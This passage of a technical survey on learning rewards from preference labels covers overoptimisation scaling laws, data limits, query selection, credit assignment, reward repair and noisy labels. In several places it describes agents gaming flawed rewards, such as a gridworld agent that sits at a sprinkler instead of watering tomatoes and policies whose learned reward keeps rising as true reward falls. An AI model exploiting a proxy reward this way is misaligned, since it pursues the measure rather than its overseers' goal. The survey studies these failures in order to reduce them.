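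A common way to collect preference data for language models is to sample N responses to a prompt and pair the best one with another, often chosen at random. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) that a larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because nearly every comparison then involves a top response and few compare middling ones. On artificial data with 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and by 131,072 comparisons it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, larger N did better when labels were scarce, and smaller N caught up as labels increased but never overtook it.

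This sampling also changes which reward the fit recovers. When the rejected response is an independent draw, the learned reward keeps the true order, but its values depend only on each response's percentile. With many possible responses, the learned reward of the best response exceeds that of the median response by about 0.69 for N = 2 and 10.4 for N = 16, whatever their true rewards are. More labels make these learned values more precise but don't bring them closer to the true rewards.

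### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much true reward a language model gains by optimising a learned one. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses without noise, keeping a tenth of them for testing. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the labels and optimised the language model against them.

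They measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the initial one by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as their probabilities diverge. For best-of-N sampling, it equals log N − (N − 1)/N. That is 1.8 for N = 16 and 10 for N = 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true reward gained was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

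where RL stands for reinforcement learning and α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, while the learned reward keeps rising. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose its formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest learned score, 0.23, and its true score was 0.48. Among 100 responses, an answer about a tornado had the highest learned score, 0.90, but its true score was −0.34.

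*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain.

Larger reward models and more data both gave higher peaks. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. In one test, training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, while 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Training four times on the same 2,000 gave 0.684, so new comparisons helped far more than repeated training. This threshold doesn't apply to every task. On Walker-walk, 1,000 labels were enough for PrefPPO to do fairly well, probably because that reward is a much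 simpler function. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

### A law for the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a formula. In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The learner has M comparisons, whose pairs were chosen without any information about the rewards, and may move up to a KL divergence of K from a starting policy that also has no such information. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

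$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives two limits and takes the smaller one. The limit from K uses the fact that rewards are normally distributed under the starting policy. A standard inequality limits the increase in average reward from moving a divergence of K from this policy to at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

The number of comparisons, M, limits the possible gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. On average, at most 2pM of these are relevant to a new prompt. The learner has no information about any other response, so picking one gains nothing on average. At best, it can pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws, whose expected value grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

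The limit would be the same if the judge revealed the exact reward of both responses instead of giving a one-bit label, because the learner is restricted by how many responses it has information about. One-bit labels are enough to nearly reach this limit. If the judge compares every pair among √(2M) responses, the learner can rank them and pick the best relevant one. For large budgets, this gets within a factor of about √2 of the limit. With Bradley–Terry noise, ranking the responses by their share of wins achieves the same growth.

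Aouad and colleagues' result measures something different from Zhu and colleagues' loss of about Λ√(d/n), so the two aren't directly comparable, even though the first looks more discouraging. Zhu and colleagues measure the distance from the best policy, and they assume a fixed set of features, so labels on some responses help to evaluate all the others. Aouad and colleagues assume independent rewards and measure the gain over the starting policy, which can keep rising slowly as the learner finds out about more responses.

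To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and fitted smaller ones with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained the smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of these and tested each learned reward on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each learned reward, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N selection reached at any N.

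For the smallest learned reward with noiseless labels, they fitted four two-parameter curves to the results from ten dataset sizes.

| Gain grows with | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, log M fitted slightly better for this model (0.954 against 0.951). For the two larger models with noiseless labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced best-of-N with a reweighting of the responses that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

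A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add only 22%. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the gain in true reward need not rise by the same percentages, but each further increase of a given size requires far more labels than the last.

The experiment's design limits how far its results apply to other settings. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve therefore measures the value of labelling new prompts, and more labels on the same prompts might help less. The researchers also used the true reward to find the best N, which a developer without access to it couldn't do. They trained no policy and fixed all the pairs in advance, so the results don't cover online methods that collect labels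 on the agent's new behaviour.

The labels in both scaling studies came from reward models, which make mistakes. On a riddle in Gao and colleagues' study, the "true" reward model gave 0.55 to an answer about a pothole, more than it gave to the correct answer, a sponge.

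## Getting more from the same number of labels

Aouad and colleagues proved their limit for compared pairs chosen without regard to the rewards. A learner can choose its questions more carefully, or use outside knowledge to interpret the answers. Many methods that do this reach a given true return with fewer labels, but that doesn't mean the learned reward is closer to the true one.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

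In active query selection, the learner keeps several candidate rewards that all fit the labels so far. It draws a large pool of unlabelled pairs, uses every candidate to predict the judge's choice on each pair, and sends the judge a pair on which the predictions differ. It then refits the candidates with the new label and repeats.

An unpredictable answer isn't always informative. If two candidates both give a pair even odds, nobody can guess the judge's answer, but it won't favour either candidate. If one gives 5% and the other 95%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the answer will almost rule out one of them. Information gain captures this difference:

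$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

Here p_i is candidate i's prediction, p̄ is the average over all M candidates, and H is the entropy in bits. The gain is 0 bits for the first pair and 0.71 bits for the second.

Learners usually get candidate rewards by training a few networks from different random starting points, which is slow. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes a faster method called PreferenceEKF. It lets the network's parameters vary in only 200 directions and keeps a normal distribution over their values. After each label, it updates this distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. It can then draw as many candidate rewards as it needs from the distribution.

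The tests covered 12 offline control tasks, including running robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each method started with 8 labelled pairs and selected 60 more to be labelled from a pool of 150,000. A simulated Bradley–Terry teacher supplied the labels and was wrong on roughly 5–15% of pairs. The score was the log-likelihood of unseen labels under the learned reward, averaged over the course of querying.

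| How the method represents its candidates | Gain from active over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a normal distribution around one fitted network) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's parameters | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

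Active selection clearly helped three of the five methods. PreferenceEKF had the best overall fit, roughly level with last-layer sampling. Active selection barely improved its fit, so its advantage came mainly from how it learned from the answers. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with simple disagreement or entropy as the selection rule, active queries no longer helped either of the two best methods.

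Zhou and Biyik then repeated the test with crowd-sourced human labels. No method predicted these labels well, and no active variant beat random queries. They think this is probably because the labels came from people with different preferences, while their method assumes a single judge. The experiment can't rule out other differences between people and simulated teachers as the cause. Still, the result matters because the main purpose of active selection is to save human effort.

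Better predictions didn't lead to better agents either. Agents trained offline on the different learned rewards all reached similar true returns, equal to or slightly below those of agents trained on the true reward.

### Asking about what the agent is doing now

Online methods also often gain little from elaborate rules for selecting queries. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to a mismatch between the queries and the agent's current behaviour. A query about behaviour the agent has abandoned may improve the reward function overall but do little to help the agent's next update.

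They first showed this in a simple navigation task. An agent starts near one corner of a square and has to reach the opposite corner, moving at most one unit in each direction per step. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal. They ran PEBBLE with only eight comparisons of five-step segments. When it chose segments at random from all past behaviour, or by disagreement between reward networks, many of the segments came from places the current agent rarely visited. When it chose at random from recent behaviour, the agent learned substantially better.

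Their full method, QPA, applies the same idea to larger tasks. It usually draws queries from the agent's last 10 runs instead of its last 100. While labels are still arriving, it also takes half of the agent's training data from those recent runs. It then cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each labelled pair of segments and gives them all the original label. This adds training data without more labelling, but some of the new labels will be wrong because part of the preferred segment can be worse than part of the other.

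| Task and number of comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker-walk, 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker-walk, 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Quadruped-walk, 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid-stand, 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid-stand, 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Door-open, 3,000 (success rate) | 80% | 84% | 100% |

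On Walker-walk, QPA did better with 60 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 150. The results on Quadruped-walk are much less certain, because each method had only five runs and a standard deviation of about 300. On Humanoid-stand, 5,000 comparisons were too few for either method.

The query selection rule accounts for at least part of the gain, since changing only that rule in PEBBLE raised returns on three walking and running tasks. QPA performed worse when it took 20% or 50% of its queries from the agent's whole history.

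Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound. If the learned reward is wrong by at most ε on average over the steps the agent takes, the agent's estimate of its future return is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ) on average, plus the error from estimating that return with a network. However, this covers only the agent's current behaviour, and to improve, the agent also needs information about actions it isn't yet taking.

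QPA looks useful for someone who only wants a policy. In the navigation task, its learned reward differed from the true one but discouraged detours more strongly. On Quadruped-run, QPA's agents scored higher than agents trained on the true reward when the judge kept giving feedback throughout training.

However, these scores come from agents trained alongside the reward. McKinney and colleagues suspected that new agents trained on learned rewards failed because the labelled behaviour covered a narrow range, and QPA narrows that range by design. QPA could therefore improve the original agent while making the reward less useful for training another one.

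### Spreading one label over many steps

A label reflects only each segment's total reward, so the learner still has to infer which steps produced that total, which is known as the credit assignment problem. With few labels, the inference depends largely on the network.

Verma and Metcalf try to narrow the choice by estimating which steps mattered. Their 2024 method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a world model, a network that predicts the next state from earlier states and actions. The world model is a transformer, so each prediction gives every earlier step an attention weight. The method averages these weights across layers and treats the result as the step's importance, α_t. The world model needs no preference labels because it learns from the agent's ordinary experience.

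The method then divides the segment's predicted return, Ĝ, between the steps according to their importance, and penalises the reward network for departing from this division:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t\,\hat G\big)^2$$

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, T is the number of steps, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a four-step segment has a learned reward of 1 at every step, and the importances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The targets are then 0.4, 0.4, 2.8 and 0.4. They still add up to 4, so replacing the learned rewards with them wouldn't change the predicted preference.

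This assumes that the steps that help predict the future are also the ones the judge cares about. Verma and Metcalf found that the two overlapped in the examples they inspected, but acknowledged that different people may focus on different steps. The division is also biased because attention weights can't be negative, so every target has the same sign as the total return. In a good segment with one serious mistake, the penalty pushes the mistake's reward towards a positive number, which is larger if the mistake was important for predicting what happened next. Only the preference labels can correct this. When Verma and Metcalf made λ so large that the labels hardly mattered, the agent learned nothing.

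They tested the method on six Meta-World tasks and three DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with a perfect simulated teacher and five runs per task. They measured reward recovery by dividing the performance of the agent trained alongside the learned reward by that of an agent trained on the true reward. Performance was success rate on the Meta-World tasks and true return on the Control Suite tasks.

| Tasks | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | Three other methods |
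|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53–0.56 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49–0.55 |

The paper reports that Hindsight PRIOR recovers 20% more reward on Meta-World and 15% more on the control tasks. These figures match its advantage over the average of the other four methods. Its gains over the best of them are 18% and 7%. Agents trained with Hindsight PRIOR were still 34% and 41% below those trained on the true reward.

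Two further tests suggest that the attention weights help. Dividing the return equally between the steps did about as well as PEBBLE and worse than Hindsight PRIOR. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% of its labels wrong beat PEBBLE with no wrong labels.

The 2024 paper also reports that, in the best case, its method reached a success rate of at least 80% on Meta-World with half the feedback. In 2022, Verma and Metcalf reported that an earlier version recovered the reward in their 8-by-8 grid after 40 queries, while PEBBLE needed 96.

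The 2022 version added two penalties to the loss. One used attention weights from a model that reconstructed the last state of a run. The other was based on how strongly each state affected the preference that a second network predicted from both runs. Both penalties were calculated from simple descriptions of the grid, such as whether the agent was at the top edge.

The 2022 gain is hard to attribute to better credit assignment. PEBBLE failed after 40 queries because its rewards were positive. But both penalties use a softmax, which converts rewards into shares of a total. Adding the same number to every reward leaves those shares unchanged, so neither penalty could directly correct the sign. The negative rewards must have arisen indirectly, perhaps because of the network's starting parameters or because its output had to lie between −1 and 1.

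A more relevant test forced both methods' rewards to be negative and compared the learned and true returns of whole runs. The distance between learned and true returns was 0.54 for the new method and 0.82 for PEBBLE. If this is the correlation distance that Gleave and colleagues use, the correlations were about 0.42 and −0.34. The new method recovered more of the reward's structure, but only moderately well.

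Metcalf and colleagues (2024) learn dynamics-aware rewards by training a network to fit the preference labels while also learning a representation of how the environment changes. Unlabelled experience can then help the network identify situations with similar consequences.

Verma and Metcalf tested a related idea by adding a different dynamics-based loss to PEBBLE. It improved the agent, but less than Hindsight PRIOR did. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) added Metcalf and colleagues' procedure to ordinary preference learning in a gridworld, and it made the results worse. They suspect the representation was insufficient for learning the reward. A result from one small grid is weak evidence about the robot tasks for which researchers developed the idea.

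### Correcting a hand-written reward

People can often write a reward that is mostly right but has a few exploitable errors. In Preference-Based Reward Repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from such a reward, called a proxy, and use preferences to learn only a correction g that they add to it.

In one gridworld, an agent should water all the tomatoes. The proxy reward function also rewards the agent for standing at a sprinkler, which only makes the tomatoes look watered, so an agent trained on it goes to the sprinkler and stays there. Correcting the reward at that one cell would fix the problem.

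The method also needs a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and the judge compares its complete runs with runs of the reference policy. If the agent is exploiting an error in the reward, the judge will often prefer even a mediocre reference policy, and that label reveals the error.

When a label contradicts the proxy, the learner could either raise the reward of the winning run or lower that of the losing run. The loss favours lowering the loser's:

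$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\text{winner})^2\big]$$

Here g(A) is the total correction over run A. The loss penalizes corrections to either run if the proxy ranked the pair correctly, and only corrections to the winner if it ranked the pair wrongly. These penalties shrink over the rounds. Without them, the learner gave high rewards to the reference policy's mistakes, and agents imitated those mistakes.

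They tested the method on this grid and on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. After two rounds, it had higher true returns than every alternative on every task except traffic, where it only matched an ordinary method that learned the reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, although each average covers only three runs.

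The number of comparisons was still large. Each round used 361 on the grid and traffic tasks, 1,521 on insulin and 6,241 on lockdowns, all with simulated labels. The lockdown comparisons paired each of 79 agent runs with each of 79 reference runs, so there was much less new behaviour to watch than in 6,241 pairs of new runs.

The repaired rewards also passed relearning tests. Training for longer gave the same or better results on traffic and lockdowns, but on insulin it eventually lowered the true return.

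The gridworld also shows the danger of asking only about the agent's current behaviour. A correction method by Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the agent's own runs. The agent passed a few tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler, and the judge preferred runs that passed more of them. The learner therefore raised the reward near that path, and the agent never explored the tomatoes in the top half of the grid. Cao and colleagues had reported good results on robot tasks, probably because their proxies already led the agent towards the goal.

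Reward repair can also get stuck. Consider four routes, with C as the reference policy's choice.

| Route | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C (reference) | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 9 |

The agent first takes A. The judge prefers C, so the learner lowers A's reward below 3 and the agent switches to B. The judge prefers B to C, which agrees with the proxy, so the learner changes nothing else and the agent never tries D. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar failure. They prove only that, with unlimited data and noiseless labels based on regret, the final agent will be at least as good as the reference policy. A version that deliberately explores uncertain alternatives has stronger guarantees, but they didn't use it in their experiments because it is impractical for complex tasks.

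### Fitting weights to proposed features

If a person can list what matters but not how much each thing matters, the learner only has to find the weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses language models to propose the list. Its method, EARS (Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification), gives two language models a description of the task and the available measurements. One acts as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, and together they write a few features as short programs and estimate a plausible range for each. For pandemic policy, features might include the number of critically ill people and the strictness of the rules.

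EARS then invents runs by choosing feature totals at random within those ranges. A judge might compare a long, strict lockdown that leaves few people critically ill with a looser one that leaves more. To make the trade-off easier to judge, EARS uses only pairs that differ in at most two features. Among these, it picks the pairs for which the preferred run is most uncertain. The learned reward is a weighted sum of the features, and learning it requires no runs in the real environment.

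In one set of experiments, a language model answered the comparisons from a written description of the goals. In the alternative, a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. The scores below are Trajectory Alignment Coefficients, where 1 means that the learned and true rewards rank the test runs identically.

| True reward | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 |
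| Insulin: low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Lockdowns: strict and steady rules | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Traffic: high average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed balanced with safe distances | 0.27 | About 0 |

The large gain on insulin suggests that a model can sometimes apply a goal to specific comparisons better than it can write the goal as a formula. But comparisons didn't help with the traffic trade-off. For lockdowns that balance strictness against infections, EARS reached only 0.32 even with a more detailed description. Comparisons can't make up for a missing feature, or for a goal that no weighted sum of the features can express.

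In other experiments, the labels came from the true reward, and EARS used them more efficiently than a method that fitted a neural network to comparisons of real runs. But this test favoured EARS in one respect, because the test runs were used both to produce the labels and to grade the result. The true reward can't score an imagined run directly, so the researchers fitted a function of the features to the true ranking of the test runs and used it to answer the queries.

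The experiments also didn't test whether people can sensibly compare imagined runs, some of which may be physically impossible. The researchers didn't train agents on the learned rewards, because training required too many resources.

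## Ambiguous, mistaken and conflicting labels

Researchers call a label noisy whenever it contradicts the true reward, which can happen for at least four reasons. Suppose judges are comparing routes for the delivery robot. If two routes are worth 8 and 8.1, a judge may have to guess. Even when one route is clearly better, a judge may press the wrong key. If the camera doesn't show the flooded yard, a judge will misjudge most pairs that include a route through it. And two judges may disagree without either being mistaken, because one wants speed and the other wants quiet.

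| Cause | Which labels go wrong | Effect of collecting more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Near-ties | Mostly those on pairs with similar returns | Errors average out, and their frequency shows how close the pair is |
| Random slips | Any label, with equal probability | The order becomes clear, but large differences look too small |
| Errors that depend on what the judge sees | Those on particular kinds of pair | None, if the judge is usually wrong about those pairs |
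| Disagreement between people | Possibly none | The average opinion becomes clear, but it may not fit any reward |

### Simulated teachers that aren't perfect

Lee and colleagues made B-Pref's imperfect teachers by changing a perfect teacher in one respect at a time. The general formula is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G_\gamma(A)-G_\gamma(B))}}, \qquad G_\gamma(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t$$

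where H is the number of steps in the segment and r_t is the true reward at step t. A perfect teacher has γ = 1 and an unlimited β.

| Teacher | Departure from the perfect teacher |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | β = 1, so close pairs often get the wrong label |
| Mistaken | Reverses the correct answer with probability ε = 0.1 |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9, so later steps count for more |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both returns are below a threshold δ |
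| Equal | Calls the pair a tie if the returns differ by less than δ |

For the short-sighted teacher, the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight. The threshold δ is a tenth of the current agent's average reward over a segment of the same length, so it rises as the agent improves. If the agent receives a total reward of 900 over 1,000 steps, δ is 4.5 for a 50-step segment.

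The stochastic and mistaken teachers often led to poor agents, while the skipping and equal teachers did little harm. On Quadruped-walk, the skipping and equal teachers even produced better agents than the perfect one. For the equal teacher, a likely reason is that a tie shows that two returns are close, whereas a perfect teacher's answer shows only which is higher. Lee and colleagues also plot results for the short-sighted teacher but draw no separate conclusion from them.

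The stochastic teacher's errors match the Bradley–Terry model's predictions exactly, so they should average out with enough labels. B-Pref's budgets may be too small for that. Choosing queries on which the reward networks disagree may also increase the share of wrong labels. On Quadruped-walk, selection rules based on uncertainty received more "equal" answers than other rules did, which means they favoured close pairs, the ones a stochastic teacher most often gets wrong. With a large dataset, many wrong labels from near-ties can do much less damage. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy runs, a third of the labels changed but the overall trend remained.

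### What random slips do to the fitted reward

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula but then presses the wrong key with probability ε. If the judge would have picked A with probability p, the labels favour A with probability

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

A learner that doesn't account for the slips treats q as p and infers a difference in return of log(q/(1 − q)). For a true difference of 3, p is 0.953. With a 10% slip rate, q is 0.862, so the learner infers a difference of only 1.83.

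| True difference | Looks like, with 10% slips | With 20% slips | With 40% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Larger reward differences still look larger, so the slips don't change the order of any pair. But they compress large differences much more than small ones. With 10% slips, an extra reward of 1 appears to be worth 0.78 if the two segments were otherwise tied, but only 0.21 if the better one was already ahead by 3, so no single step reward fits both comparisons.

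This can change the best policy. Suppose a walking robot's true reward is -6 for a fall and -1 for each slow step. The labels compare segments with and without a fall, and with and without one slow step, and 10% of them are wrong. The learned reward is then -2.18 for a fall and -0.78 for a slow step. Three slow steps total -2.33, so an agent maximizing the learned reward would fall to avoid them, although a fall is really twice as bad. Comparing a fall directly with three slow steps would expose the problem.

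If the slip rate is known, the learner can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a correction for Direct Preference Optimization, and the same algebra works for an ordinary reward network. Where a label favours A over B, the learner replaces the usual loss L(A ≻ B) with

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A\succ B) - \varepsilon\,L(B\succ A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

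On average, this equals the loss the learner would have computed from labels without slips, but it varies more by chance. With 10% slips, the formula multiplies the two losses by 1.125 and −0.125. With 40%, it multiplies them by 3 and −2, so each wrong label has a large effect. For close pairs, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to reach the same precision, or 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

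Correcting for flipped labels doesn't always help much in practice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tests a related correction on language data in which the researchers deliberately flipped labels. These labels marked single responses as good or bad instead of comparing two. The correction raised the share of variation that the reward model explained from 8.7% to 11.6% on HelpSteer, from 39.5% to 40.9% on UltraFeedback and from 64.2% to 66.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

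A simpler remedy, label smoothing, replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. This makes the network less confident but treats right and wrong labels the same way. When Lee and colleagues tried it on Walker-walk with 500 comparisons from the mistaken teacher, it helped only marginally.

### Losses and filters that discount bad labels

Another approach needs no estimate of the slip rate. Muslimani and colleagues show that their loss, Soft-TAC, tolerates wrong labels under certain conditions. For any pair, the losses under the two possible labels add up to 2. If the correct label would give a loss of L and the label is wrong with probability η, the expected loss is

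$$(1-\eta)\,L + \eta\,(2-L) = 2\eta + (1-2\eta)\,L$$

If noise flips every pair's label with the same probability η, and the losses for the two possible labels add up to a constant, then the expected loss is a shifted and rescaled version of the clean one. The same reward minimises both as long as η is below one half. Cross-entropy doesn't have this property because its losses for the two labels don't add up to a constant.

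With non-uniform noise, η varies from pair to pair, for example because similar runs are harder to compare. This gives some pairs more weight than others, which is harmless if one reward achieves the lowest possible loss on every pair. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the best reward stays the same if every η is below one half and the network can represent a reward that orders all the pairs correctly. Their proof takes the limit as α, which sets how sharp the loss is, goes to infinity. Only the order of each pair matters in that limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the size of the reward differences. Their experiments, however, used α = 1.

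A small example shows how Soft-TAC and cross-entropy respond to a wrong label. Five items have feature values from 0 to 4, and the learner must find one weight that turns the feature into a reward. Four labels correctly favour the item with the higher value and one is wrong. With Soft-TAC, the wrong label soon had almost no effect, and the weight rose to about 2.3. With cross-entropy, the wrong label kept lowering the weight. The weight that minimises cross-entropy here is about 0.5, which still puts all five items in the right order but makes the differences in reward between them smaller.

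Other methods try to identify the wrong labels. RIME (2024) uses a filter that compares each label with the learned reward's prediction. It keeps labels that roughly agree with the prediction and reverses those that contradict it most strongly. If the learned reward puts A ahead by 3 and the label favours B, the label's loss is 3.05 and the filter may reverse the label. RIME performs well with up to 30% of labels flipped at random. TREND (2025) uses three reward networks, each selecting trustworthy labels to train the others, and copes with up to 40%, but it also needs demonstrations of the task.

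*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a second network to set the weight of each label used to train a language model. Its inputs include the difference between the two responses' implied rewards and whether the model's preference stays the same when the prompt is reworded. On a dataset of summaries, the network gave clearly different weights to correct and flipped labels when 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped, but the weights overlapped more at 40%. The flips were random, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles errors that follow a pattern.

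### Errors that depend on what the judge sees

Filters often have more trouble when the errors follow a pattern. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, model this by letting the chance of an error, N(A, B), depend on the pair:

$$P_{\text{label}}(A\succ B) = P^*(A\succ B)\,\big(1-N(A,B)\big) + P^*(B\succ A)\,N(A,B)$$

P* gives the preferences of a teacher who makes none of these errors. If N is constant, the formula reduces to the one for random slips. If N is above one half for some kind of pair and the teacher is otherwise perfect, most labels on those pairs are wrong, and adding more labels makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

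They tested RIME on three walking and running tasks and three Meta-World arm tasks, with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong. In some tests, the errors fell on segments that looked alike, with similarity measured directly or after a neural network had compressed the segments. In others, they fell on pairs whose joint torques differed greatly, since violent movements are hard to judge, or on pairs that had nearly equal rewards under the current learned reward function. Hybrid tests combined these patterns. The table shows average final returns over five runs with 30% of labels wrong.

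| Where the errors fall | Walker-walk | HalfCheetah | Quadruped-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar segments, measured directly | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Similar segments, after compression | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Large torque differences | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Nearly equal learned returns | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Nearly equal learned returns and similar segments | 369 | 295 | 156 |
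| Nearly equal learned returns and large torque differences | 338 | 403 | 130 |

Standard deviations were often above 100, so many of these differences are uncertain. When 10% of labels were wrong, the eight patterns led to lower returns than random errors in 83% of comparisons across the three tasks. The figure was 46% at an error rate of 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. For the hybrid that used torque, the researchers tried several mixtures and chose one separately for each task and error rate, which may exaggerate its effect.

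Label errors are hard to filter on pairs with nearly equal learned returns, because the right and wrong labels both have a loss of about 0.69. These errors can still be serious, since the true returns may not be close. Early in training, for example, the reward network may not yet distinguish falling from walking. If the judge mislabels such pairs, the errors train the network toward the wrong preference at the stage when correct labels would help most.

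Errors linked to torque can be easier for RIME to handle than random ones, perhaps because it can detect the feature they share. The arm tasks used the arm's movement in place of torque. With 40% of labels wrong on Button Press, one of these tasks, the average return was 1,238 for random errors, 2,907 for errors linked to movement and 68 for errors on pairs with nearly equal learned returns.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter: PEBBLE; SURF, which adds labels predicted by its reward network; and RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where its reward networks disagree. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker-walk and 56% on Quadruped-walk. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against relying on filters, but four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, and RIME did worse than that only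 on HalfCheetah. SURF was often the worst, probably because it copied errors into its extra labels.

The researchers suggest giving less weight to pairs the judge is likely to get wrong. This requires knowing in advance what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### Error rates in real labels

The share of wrong labels can be a poor predictor of how much they harm training. Li and colleagues used a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of images from CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. The model was wrong on 46% of pairs, which is close to guessing. Agents trained on its labels still got a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for agents trained with the same share of random errors. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, so agents could still learn from its labels to avoid obviously bad positions.

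On a Meta-World task in which a robot arm moves a ball into a goal, the same model was wrong on 46% of pairs and the agents failed. A model with 72 billion parameters was wrong on 30%, but its agents also failed. The task requires judging depth, and the goal sometimes hid the ball from the camera.

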